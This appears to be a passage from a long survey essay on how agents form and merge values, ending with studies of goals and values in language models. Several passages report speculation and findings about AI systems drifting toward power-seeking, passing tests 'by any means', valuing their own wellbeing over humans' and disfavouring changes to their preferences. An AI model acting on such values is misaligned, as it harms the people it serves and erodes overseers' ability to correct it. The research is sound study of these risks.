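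Wentworth and Lorell thought most of this was compatible with their view. The world-model includes the self, so a person can estimate one value for a thing and another for pursuing it. They still disagree with Byrnes about what happens when somebody disowns a motive. Wentworth and Lorell would say he has discovered that the motive is unreliable evidence. Byrnes would say he has come to dislike the thought of acting on the motive, and then describes it as an outside force. One of Byrnes's examples is a person whose allergy pill makes her sleepy. At first she blames the pill and tries to keep working. Later she decides she doesn't care about work and just wants to go to bed. Her attitude to the pill's chemical effect has changed, though the effect itself is the same throughout.

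Pope and Turner's argument about the genome raises a problem for Byrnes's account. If admiration is a reward in itself, some innate circuit has to detect it, but "being admired" is the kind of learned concept that they argue the genome can't locate. The circuit might respond to simpler signs, such as a smile or a direct gaze, but someone still has to show which signs the brain uses and how they could support anything as elaborate as Martin's interest in cars.

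### Values and what people ought to value

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth gave a simpler test, in which people find out what they value by imagining various things and noticing which ones produce a feeling of yearning, or "yumminess". He contrasted these values with Goodness, meaning whatever a society tells its members to value. People learn that it is good to share and obey their teachers because others keep telling them so. Sometimes this conflicts with what they want, as when a society teaches a gay man to be ashamed of his attraction to men. He usually remains attracted to men and also becomes anxious or lonely.

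Byrnes again replied that Wentworth was describing desires rather than values. He also thought the contrast left out norms that people have made their own. For example, a 12-year-old girl might be thrilled to wear a crop top with huge tracksuit bottoms. She learned from celebrities and older teenagers that this was stylish, but her thrill is real, and she would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them.

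Wentworth accepted that such a style can be one of the girl's values wherever she got it, as long as the style produces the feeling by itself. If she mostly feels anxiety, or a longing for people to like her, then being liked is the value and the clothes are a means to it. By this test, Martin's value was admiration, since the car didn't give him the feeling without it. The test might have had a different result at home, though, because he may well have imagined the car with other people looking on.

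Another commenter pointed out that he values helping friends who are ill, but feels only annoyance at the thought of buying their groceries. Wentworth's procedure partly resolves this objection. When he imagines the mathematical theory of minds he hopes for, he first feels discouraged that he hasn't found it, so he sets that feeling aside and imagines the finished theory. The commenter could likewise imagine his friend well fed. But some people keep promises without any warm feeling about the result, and it seems wrong to conclude that they don't value honesty.

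The most serious objection concerned a sadist who loves to torture animals and refrains only because society disapproves. Wentworth's view seems to imply that the sadist should torture animals as far as he can get away with it. Wentworth answered that the sadist has practical reasons to hold back, since other people care about animals. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. His position is consistent, but it shows that his use of "values" has little to do with ethics. He doesn't recommend ignoring social rules, and he warns that people who follow their feelings of the moment tend to end up broke or friendless. In *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*, published nine days later, he argued that one can keep the useful parts of Goodness without most of the rest.

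### Aims that people read into their own past

A baby cries, turns away from pain and looks at faces, but it has no ambitions or principles. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests that people acquire many such values by asking, in effect, what goal a single coherent agent would have had if it had done everything they have done so far. They then adopt that goal and pursue it more deliberately than before. Benson-Tilsen calls this the FIAT hypothesis, for Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos (*telos* is Greek for an end or purpose).

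The process can repeat, because the goals people adopt shape their later behaviour, which they then interpret in turn. They can also interpret other people's behaviour. In an example that Benson-Tilsen takes from Jordan Peterson, a small girl reaches for a glass sculpture and her mother pulls her hand away. The girl learns that the sculpture is precious, and may come to treat it as precious herself.

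Martin may have bought his first good car without much reason, perhaps because it was on offer and people were nice about it. Looking back, he decided he must be a car enthusiast, so he subscribed to magazines and learned about engines. After his year abroad, he can interpret the same history better as that of somebody who wanted status. If he adopts this interpretation, he may pursue status in new ways, such as seeking a title or a seat on a committee. But he could also decide that he had always been drawn to good workmanship, and take up watchmaking. None of these is what he had really wanted all along, because he wanted nothing so definite until he adopted one of them. He can be wrong only in that an interpretation may fit his past badly.

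Benson-Tilsen lists behaviour that the hypothesis might explain. People are more likely to put a large, ugly sign in their garden if they have already agreed to a small one with a similar message. People also keep investing in failing projects. In both cases, they seem to treat their past actions as a sign of what is important. But the evidence is mixed, since a good deed sometimes makes people feel free to behave worse afterwards.

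He also admits that the hypothesis could easily explain too much. For example, babies take a special interest in snakes and many adults fear them, perhaps because children notice their own interest and conclude that snakes are dangerous, yet babies are also interested in faces and don't generally grow up to fear those. Some predictions are more definite. People who adopt a value only to make a good impression should tend to abandon it when nobody is watching, whereas people who adopt it because it made sense of their past should mostly keep to it in private.

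The largest gap in the hypothesis is that it doesn't specify how people choose among interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even a preference for simple interpretations wouldn't settle the choice. This is a serious problem for an observer who wants to know what Martin values. It is less serious for Martin, who only has to settle on one interpretation, because adopting it makes it true from then on. If Benson-Tilsen is right, Martin would also be easy to influence, because a friend, an advertiser or a computer program that tells him what his past shows about him would partly determine what he values next.

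## How separate values are combined or stay separate

Martin values status, but he presumably also values his health, his friends and an occasional quiet evening. Some of these values will favour different plans, and something in him has to determine which one he follows. On one view, a capable agent gradually merges its values into a single standard, or at least a short list. On the other, the values stay distinct and the agent remains a coalition of them.

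### Value compilation

*Value Formation* describes how an agent with a planner might merge its values, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. The planner first infers what target each heuristic serves. It then searches its world-model for a later variable that two of these targets jointly control. If it finds one, it concludes that controlling this variable was the purpose of both heuristics. It replaces the two targets with this variable as its new value and looks for further mergers.

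Suppose the coin agent had a planner and two heuristics, one that keeps the character moving right and one that keeps it away from enemies. The two heuristics together nearly always bring the character to the end of the level alive, so the planner might adopt "reach the end alive" as its value. On a level that ran from right to left, the first heuristic would push the character against the right-hand wall, but the planner would turn it left, toward the end.

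In training, the same two heuristics also nearly always brought the character to the coin. The planner could therefore have adopted "get the coin" instead, and the procedure doesn't determine which it should choose. Ruthenis accepts that several sets of final values may fit the same heuristics. He thinks this hardly matters for a person, because any of these sets would represent the person's desires fairly well. For an AI system, though, only some sets may be safe for humans.

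Losing interest in the original targets can greatly change behaviour. Ruthenis imagines a woman who is averse to murder and decides that her real objection is to people dying. She then becomes willing to kill a serial killer, which she would not have considered before. He worries that an AI system that cared about humanity might start to see it as one instance of something more abstract and give it up for a better instance, much as Martin might exchange his car for a yacht.

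Some targets have no later variable in common, so they stay separate. A person's taste in fruit and her opinion of the Oxford comma are probably an example. When targets conflict, the planner can add up the strengths of the heuristics and look for the plan that minimizes the total. Ruthenis assumes that each heuristic already has such a strength, which grows as the thing it controls moves away from its target.

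If one value always loses to another, the agent may suppress it completely. But if the losing value was formed by merging other values, the agent can split it up and try again to reconcile the parts with the competing value. For example, a man's wish to smoke may conflict with his concern for his health. If he smokes to relax and feel cool, he might get both from a stylish fidget toy.

### Liking and fearing spiders

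Ruthenis argues that the result can depend on the order in which the agent merges its values. Suppose that a woman likes looking at spiders, likes learning about their biology, and wants to flee when one is near. These three feelings are equally strong, with a strength of 1 each. She lives where spiders are rare, but she looks at pictures and reads about them online every day, so she merges the two likings into a single value, "I like spiders". Ruthenis expects a merged value to be about as strong as the original values added together, so this one has a strength of 2. Then she moves to a country full of spiders and discovers her fear, which has a strength of 1.

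What she does next depends on how the strengths grow. Let d be her distance from a spider in metres, and suppose that the liking draws her towards d = 0 while the fear draws her towards d = 10. If each pull grows in proportion to the distance from its target, the total she wants to minimise is

2d + (10 − d) = 10 + d

This is smallest at d = 0, so she walks right up to the spider and the fear has no effect on where she stands. If the pulls grow with the square of the distance, the total is

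2d² + (10 − d)²

This is smallest at d ≈ 3.3, so she watches from a few metres away. These correspond to the two outcomes Ruthenis suggests, in which she either suppresses the fear or comes to like spiders only from a distance.

He thinks that if she had encountered all three feelings at once, the fear would have counterbalanced the likings, and she would have concluded that spiders are quite neat but frighten her. But adding the strengths doesn't give this result, because two likings of strength 1 outweigh a fear of strength 1 by 2 to 1 whether or not she merges the likings first.

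The order matters only if she loses something along the way. Suppose she compares values in pairs and deletes any value that loses. If she has already merged the likings, the fear loses 2 to 1 and she deletes it. If she meets all three at once, she compares the fear with each liking separately, and it ties 1–1 both times. She therefore keeps all three and has mixed feelings about spiders.

Ruthenis doesn't specify a rule like this, but in his account the agent does stop caring about the original targets. In people, he suggests, the merged value receives the reinforcement that would have gone to the values it came from, and those values fade. An AI system whose connections no longer change would keep all its original heuristics, so it could undo a bad merger and start again. Its final values might therefore not depend on the order of the mergers.

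A heuristic can also gain influence by interfering with the merging of values. Ruthenis gives the example of a veto on any line of thought that leads to the conclusion that you must hate your friends. Another example is a block on merging values beyond a certain point, which is how he explains people who live by fixed moral rules. If the woman's fear also made her flinch from imagining a spider up close, she might never form the general value "I like spiders". The fear would then keep its influence, even though it was weaker than her likings combined. Ruthenis expects heuristics of this kind to have a disproportionate influence on the agent's final values. People also adopt ready-made values from religions and philosophies, so their final values may have little to do with the heuristics they started from.

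### Value systematization

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a similar process, in which an agent learns to represent its values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to physicists learning to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. Utilitarians start with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to see most of them as consequences of caring about welfare.

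Ruthenis's agent looks for something that its old targets jointly cause, while Ngo's looks for a simple description that covers them. The two searches can lead to the same result, but they don't have to. For example, somebody who dislikes litter, whaling and the felling of old trees may become an environmentalist because the three are alike, without thinking that they all affect the same thing.

Ngo thinks that agents balance simplicity against conservatism, the wish to preserve the values they already have. Conservatism explains why most people don't become utilitarians, since they would have to accept too many conclusions they find repugnant. Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI system that learned to value resources, and then trained only in settings where money was the sole resource, might keep just the value of acquiring money if that was simpler.

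His main worry is that an AI system might start with mostly acceptable values and then systematize them badly. For instance, a system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. He admits that this is very speculative. He also gives reasons why systematization might be weaker in AI systems than in people. Brains are small and learn from little data, so they may need simple values more than large networks do.

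In the comments, Ruthenis wrote that he used to hold almost the same view. He asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would rewrite itself to care about some W that summarises them. He thought the agent might use W as a shortcut, but would check from time to time that W still served X, Y and Z.

He now preferred a simpler explanation. A good world-model describes the world at several levels, from individual people up to whole economies. An agent that cares only about Alice and Bob may find it useful to plan at the level of the economy, so it works out how good each state of the economy is likely to be for them:

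u_high(e) = E[ u_low | e ]

Here e is a state of the economy and u_low is the agent's utility from how Alice and Bob are doing. The agent can store the result and then spend most of its time trying to improve the economy, but it still cares about the economy only for Alice and Bob's sake. On this account, human values become broader because people forget which values were the originals, and a more careful agent would not forget.

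Ngo replied that the old values are often too poorly defined to go back to. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, but wrong to push someone in front of it. Yet they also think that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. They have no settled way to decide such cases until they find a broader principle.

This reply works best where the old values don't clearly determine what to do, because the agent then has to add something, and a simple general rule is a natural addition. It works less well for another of Ngo's examples, in which a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian and starts to lie whenever lying is useful. Her old value clearly ruled out lying, so to override it she would need a preference for simplicity stronger than her attachment to honesty. Ruthenis doubted that people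 often prefer simplicity that strongly, and pointed out that the simplest values would be no values at all.

### Goals that compete for control

Both of these accounts describe complicated motives becoming simpler, whereas a model of child development is meant to explain how a few simple needs become complicated. An infant needs to be close to a caregiver and also needs to explore. Each need grows stronger while the infant attends to the other, so an infant who is being held comes to want to explore, and once on the floor soon wants to be held again. Switching back and forth keeps the infant busy but achieves little.

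The infant resolves the conflict between exploring and being held by finding something that partly satisfies both needs. If it learns that a smile from across the room is almost as good as being held, it can explore while looking back for the smile. Looking for the smile then becomes a goal in its own right. Later conflicts produce more abstract goals, such as praise, good grades and acceptance. Since chance and teaching affect which solutions a child tries, one child may win approval by reading and another by playing sport.

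The infant's original needs stay active, unlike the old targets that Ruthenis's planner discards. If smiles stopped meaning that the caregiver was near, the infant should go back to wanting to be held. The new goals also differ, because the smile helps to satisfy the infant's older needs, whereas the planner adopts something that its old targets help to cause.

Some people hope that an AI system with several separate needs would never pursue one goal at the expense of everything else, because its other needs would keep growing until it attended to them. People with addictions, for example, still seek company. This hope seems plausible as long as no single activity satisfies every need. If the system found an easy way to satisfy all its needs at once, competition between them would no longer restrain it.

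### Harsanyi's theorem

If the parts of an agent do merge completely, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 says what form the result must take. Harsanyi was concerned with people in a society, but the mathematics applies equally to values within one agent. Suppose that

- each part's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and have the utility function uᵢ
- the whole agent's preferences satisfy the same axioms
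- whenever every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole.

Then the utility function of the whole must be a weighted sum of the others, apart from a constant:

U(ω) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(ω) + c

The third condition implies that U can depend on a lottery only through the expected utility the lottery gives each part. U and the parts' utilities are all averages over the same probabilities, so for each of them, the value of a mixture of two lotteries is the same mixture of the two lotteries' values. U must therefore be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. If the whole also prefers any lottery that some part prefers and no part opposes, all the weights can be positive.

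The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the parts form a whole that satisfies the axioms, and a coalition might reasonably reject that assumption. Suppose one part of Martin wants a holiday by the sea and another, equally strong, wants the mountains. Each gets a utility of 1 from its own choice and 0 from the other. An equally weighted sum of their utilities is indifferent between the sea, the mountains and tossing a coin to decide. But a coalition that cared about fairness might prefer the coin toss to picking either one. This violates independence, which requires that a mixture of two equally good options be no better than either.

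A utility function can still describe the agent's behaviour if "the sea, after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the sea, because that part always wins". But a utility function over complete histories can describe any behaviour, so the claim that the agent has one becomes nearly uninformative.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. The scale of each part's utilities is arbitrary, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses a common scale. Ruthenis's heuristic strengths would provide one, though perhaps not a fair one. He notes that one heuristic's strength might range from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, in which case the second would always outweigh the first.

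Finally, the theorem assumes that the parts agree about probabilities. Suppose that a chest contains either coins or gems. One part wants coins and is 90% sure that the chest contains coins, while another wants gems and is 90% sure that it contains gems. If they open the chest, each gets a utility of 1 if it finds what it wants and 0 otherwise. They can instead take a mixed bag that is worth 0.6 to each of them. Both prefer the chest, which they expect to be worth 0.9. If they merge with equal weights and a single probability p that the chest contains coins, the chest is worth p + (1 − p) = 1 in total and the bag is worth 1.2. The merged agent therefore takes the bag whatever p is, even though both parts preferred the chest. However, they both preferred it only because at least one of them was badly wrong about its contents.

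### Voting, auctions and markets

In 2025, Ngo proposed thinking of an agent as a coalition of parts with a decision procedure, which should give each part a reason to be honest. He argued against treating a single utility function as the natural result of combining the parts, objecting that adding utilities is very inflexible because it leaves only the weights to decide.

Summing the parts' values gives them no reason to report those values honestly. Suppose that Martin's two parts, one wanting a holiday by the sea and the other in the mountains, could also agree on a lake, which is worth 0.6 to each. The lake then wins with a total of 1.2, against 1 for the sea and 1 for the mountains. But if the first part claims that the sea is worth 3 to it, the sea wins. The other part can exaggerate too, and before long the numbers no longer measure how much either holiday matters.

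An auction can keep the parts of an agent from exaggerating how much they value an option. Suppose each part has a limited budget of influence and bids for control of an afternoon. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If exploring is worth 8 to one part and resting is worth 5 to another, and both bid their true values, the exploring part wins and pays 5. If the resting part bids 9 instead, it wins but pays 8 for something worth 5 to it, so it does best by bidding its true value. When both bid their true values, the exploring part has less to spend afterward, so the resting part is more likely to win another day.

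Ngo would use auctions to choose actions, prediction markets to form beliefs, and voting to decide the whole agent's values. In a prediction market, the parts would bet on what will happen next, and those that predicted well would gain influence over the agent's beliefs. The two parts with the chest could bet against each other and then open it, and the one that was wrong would lose some influence.

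Voting can still reward dishonesty. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule that involves no chance and can select any of three or more options, either one voter is a dictator or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. The argument for honest bidding in auctions is also limited, because it assumes that the parts bid for one thing at a time and know what it is worth to them.

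Heuristics are also probably too simple to bargain. Ruthenis points out that one heuristic generally has no information about another's purpose. Training can wire two heuristics to fire together or suppress each other, but they can't make new deals as circumstances change. He thinks human heuristics may come closer to negotiating, because they keep learning throughout life. A heuristic could still exaggerate without any strategy. If training happened to strengthen whichever heuristics were in control when things went well, those that fired too strongly might gain influence.

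### When a coalition benefits all its members

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part of an agent would be better off in a coalition. They represent each part by a goal distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, as in active inference, so its utility from an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). The coalition combines the parts by multiplying their distributions:

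P(o) ∝ Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

The weights βᵢ add up to 1. A part benefits if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Suppose two parts with equal weights are choosing among three ways to spend an evening. Both assign probability 0.9 to seeing friends. The first assigns 0.08 to the cinema and 0.02 to the gym, and the second assigns 0.02 to the cinema and 0.08 to the gym. The coalition's probabilities are about 0.918 for friends and 0.041 for each of the others. Each part's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360. Both gain because the coalition puts more probability on seeing friends, the option they agree on.

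Lee and colleagues prove that a coalition can't benefit every part when there are only two outcomes, because making one outcome more likely helps one part and hurts the other. Nor can it benefit every part if it averages their distributions instead of multiplying them. Averaging amounts to choosing a part at random and letting it decide, which can be very bad for the rest. Even with three or more outcomes, some groups of parts have no set of positive weights that benefits every part.

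The gains from joining depend on an unusual baseline, in which a part acting alone does not always choose its favourite outcome. A part that always did could gain nothing by joining. In the example, each part would do best by its own measure if the friends were certain, but alone it chooses them only 90% of the time. This baseline seems reasonable for a network that samples its outputs, but less so for a planner.

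Multiplying the distributions is also equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the log-utilities and turning the result back into probabilities. The coalition's utility function therefore has the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires. This means an agent made up of a coalition can rank outcomes as a merged agent would, as long as its parts and their weights stay the same.

### Agents made of agents

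Agents often consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments and states of citizens. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, thinks the theory of such coalitions is a critical missing piece of AI alignment (*Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan 2024). In *Hierarchical agency*, he counts something as a case of hierarchical agency if it helps to take the intentional stance towards both the whole and its parts. A corporation usually qualifies, but a crowd in a shopping centre doesn't. The whole needn't be more powerful than its members. For example, a university's tea society may have some agency of its own, but probably not much.

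Kulveit sets three requirements for a mathematical theory of these systems. First, it should describe wholes and parts as the same type of object, so that we can apply it again at the next level up. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, since a contract isn't an agent. Second, it should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency while its parts lose it. Third, its objects should represent something like goals or beliefs. He likes active inference because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs. The framework of Lee and colleagues partly meets the first and third requirements, since their coalition is another probability distribution and can join a larger coalition.

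He applies the same idea to individual minds. Some people run what he calls an internal dictatorship, suppressing many of their own motives. He would rather have his desires cooperate and "trust the whole". He hopes a good theory could explain what it would mean for an agent to be kind to its parts, or for its values to change in a way that all its parts would consider fair. Value compilation could easily fail that standard, because the woman's fear of spiders does not affect a merger that takes place before she meets any.

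Kulveit also doubts that people systematize their values as thoroughly as they claim. In his comments on *Value systematization*, he suggested that many self-described utilitarians have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them. He thought the brain has many layers, from bodily sensations up to general beliefs, and that each layer constantly adjusts to those above and below it, which could explain abstract values without a separate process of systematization. For example, someone who feels cold learns that she needs to stay warm, and from that learns to want a coat. Ngo agreed that this happens, but replied that a process common to everyone doesn't explain why some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence.

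### How strong is the pressure to merge?

Ruthenis gives several reasons for an agent to merge its values. If different heuristics take control from moment to moment, the agent will undo its own work and others may exploit it. Consulting a long list of separate values is slow. A general value also applies in situations where narrow ones don't. For example, someone who cares about everyone's welfare can make moral judgements even in an alien civilisation, where the manners of her village would be no guide.

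The first reason supports coordination more than merging. An auction can stop two parts from undoing each other's work, and the debate about coherence suggests that an agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences. The argument from speed is also weaker than it looks, because an agent can store a useful summary of its values and still keep the originals, as in Ruthenis's later explanation. The argument from unfamiliar situations seems the strongest, but an agent can meet this need by adding a broad value without deleting the narrow ones.

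The human evidence suggests that the pressure to merge values is modest and uneven. Ngo observes that people systematize their morals but hardly ever their taste in food. Even in morals, the habit may be partly cultural. One of his commenters cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that educated Westerners are especially inclined to justify moral judgements by appeal to harm. If merging simply resulted from planning well, it should be about equally common everywhere. Many people manage well enough by following whichever of their conflicting values feels stronger at the time.

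Both views may also exaggerate how separate values are to begin with. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a single human value is spread out rather than contained in one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. For example, a man who meets an old friend after many years may feel a moment's warmth that soon fades, because the habits and expectations that made up the friendship have gone. If values are spread out like this, neither adding two of them together nor letting them bid against each other is a well-defined operation.

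In simpler systems, a researcher could try to tell the two kinds of agent apart by breaking the link between an old target and the value that replaced it. Suppose an agent learned to collect keys and gems when both opened doors. If it has merged these targets into "open doors", it should stop collecting gems once it learns that they no longer open anything. If the two targets survive in a coalition, it should keep collecting gems, at least when this takes little effort. To rule out habit, the researcher could put the gems where the agent has to plan a new route to reach them.

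If the parts of an agent bargain through an auction, a part that has just won should have less influence over the next decision, even if the options are the same. The agent would then tend to alternate between the parts' goals. In a merged agent, each value's contribution to a decision depends only on the outcome being considered. A merged agent might also alternate if it liked variety or grew tired of gems, so the researcher would have to look inside the agent for a record of which part had won and check whether erasing that record stopped the alternation.

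The maze-solving network fits neither description well. Mini and colleagues could weaken its attraction to the cheese without stopping it from heading for the corner, so its aims had not fully merged. But it has no memory, so it can't keep track of which aim it followed last time. Its aims are separate in the way two forces on a ball are, and it moves according to their combined effect, without any agreement between them.

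## Goals and values in language models

A language model starts out as a network trained to predict text, using an enormous amount of human writing. In this stage, called pre-training, the network is given the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts its connections to make the actual next token more probable. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant. They collect judgements of its answers from people or other models, and adjust the network to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The assistant becomes an agent when someone gives it a task and it acts repeatedly, using the outcome of each action to choose the next.

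### What each stage of training could supply

Unlike Ruthenis's game-player, which learns to act before it understands the world, a language model learns about the world before anyone asks it to do anything. Its world-model therefore most likely comes from pre-training. Predicting the end of a chess commentary or a set of directions is easier if you can keep track of the board or the route. The Othello network represented the board, and in 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of places and dates in models trained on ordinary text.

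Pre-training could also supply part of a planner. Much writing describes people pursuing goals, and Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network that predicts those people's plans might reuse the same machinery to make its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models settled on later words before writing the ones that led up to them. But a network can predict a plan without sharing its goal, as when it continues a story about a burglar without wanting to steal anything. Reinforcement learning on long tasks should strengthen planning further, because it rewards plans that work and not just plans that sound plausible.

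Many of a language model's goals come from the prompt, the text that sets its task. Post-training makes the network carry out a request instead of continuing it as a document. It could also add goals that nobody specified, such as getting code past the tests by any means. Pre-training includes text about how developers train models, so the network may already have a concept of reward before post-training. This would remove one of the obstacles Ruthenis saw to an agent adopting reward as its goal.

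Values are harder to identify in language models than goals are. Minai calls language models passive, unlike animals, whose drives, such as hunger and curiosity, make them act. A language model does nothing until it receives some text, but an agent that needs input to start acting could still have lasting standards that affect how it pursues its task.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI has made freely available. In their February 2026 experiments, they prompted the model with a square grid of symbols for walls, open spaces, the agent and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned briefly in writing, chose one of four directions, and then saw the updated grid. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from open rooms to mazes.

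The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore not relying on a rule like "keep going right", a rule that would explain the coin agent's behaviour.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key as an intermediate goal and reached the final goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In other grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text that keys mean progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association.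 The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected keys it didn't need, but it had learned to do so by playing.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's internal activity just before it began to reason, to identify what was at a given square from its coordinates. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified about 39% of squares, while a small neural network identified about 76%. Either the model stores the map in a complicated form, or the more powerful probe computes part of the map itself. The probes rarely missed the goal square, but they often labelled its neighbours as the goal too, and they were poor at finding walls. Even on the largest grids, the best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions.

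A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes, just as a wrong map explains why Levine's drone lands in traffic. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better, at about 87% against 82.5% for the decoded map, perhaps because the model can reread the grid while it reasons. The decoded map did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but each extra position makes it easier for a move to count as right.

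Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using the model's activity before reasoning and 66.5% using the activity after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline here because real routes often continue in the same direction. The map became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a general picture of the grid towards the next step.

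These plans are much fainter than those in the Sokoban network, and it is less clear that the model uses them. The researchers took activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted it into one layer at a time, but this never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in every layer did change the move, but replacing it for the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid.

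The probes also don't show that the model represents the goal square *as a goal*. The prompt marks the square with a letter, so a network that only kept track of letters would represent it too. A better test would keep the grid the same but tell the model to avoid the marked square, or to go to the key instead. If an internal signal switched from one target to the other and the model's actions changed with it, that signal would be a good candidate for a representation of the goal.

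### Ability and effort

An agent that does badly may be unable to do better, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

Here R is the model's average score, R₀ is the average score for acting at random, and R_c is the score the model could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model is capable of 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with limited ability can still score 1 if it does as well as it can. This isn't true of the measures of Orseau and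 colleagues and of MacDermott and colleagues, which don't separate trying from succeeding.

Everitt and colleagues estimate R_c by testing each part of the task separately. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging nine readings reduces the error to about a third of that. The researchers first ask the model only to find the height of one block, and record the error in its answer. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that accurately and picked the two that seemed tallest.

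"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. No model was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the goal-directedness score measures something about the model and not just the task, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but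 not fully so.

The method assumes that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones, and that they understand how the parts fit together. The transcripts mostly support the second assumption. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Post-training may have taught a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either would be a reason to stop measuring. A low score might therefore reflect a second goal instead of weak pursuit of the first. One could test this by making extra measurements add almost no length or time, for instance by letting the model request fifty readings in one short command.

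### A utility function for a chatbot

Values should show up across many choices, not just in one task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed language models two descriptions at a time, asked which event they would prefer, and required a one-letter answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, then fitted a utility to each event.

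Because the answers varied, they used a model in which the utility of an event x is itself random, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could then check whether the fitted utilities predicted choices they hadn't used in the fitting.

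The predictions were better for larger and more capable models, which were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce such a cycle in about a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

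Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and they found some of these values disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed.

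The figure of ten to one depends on a further calculation. For each country, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives with a curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. When a is small, the model's preferences barely change between one life and a hundred, so even a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate. A ratio of ten might therefore reflect low sensitivity to the number of lives as much as a strong bias between countries.

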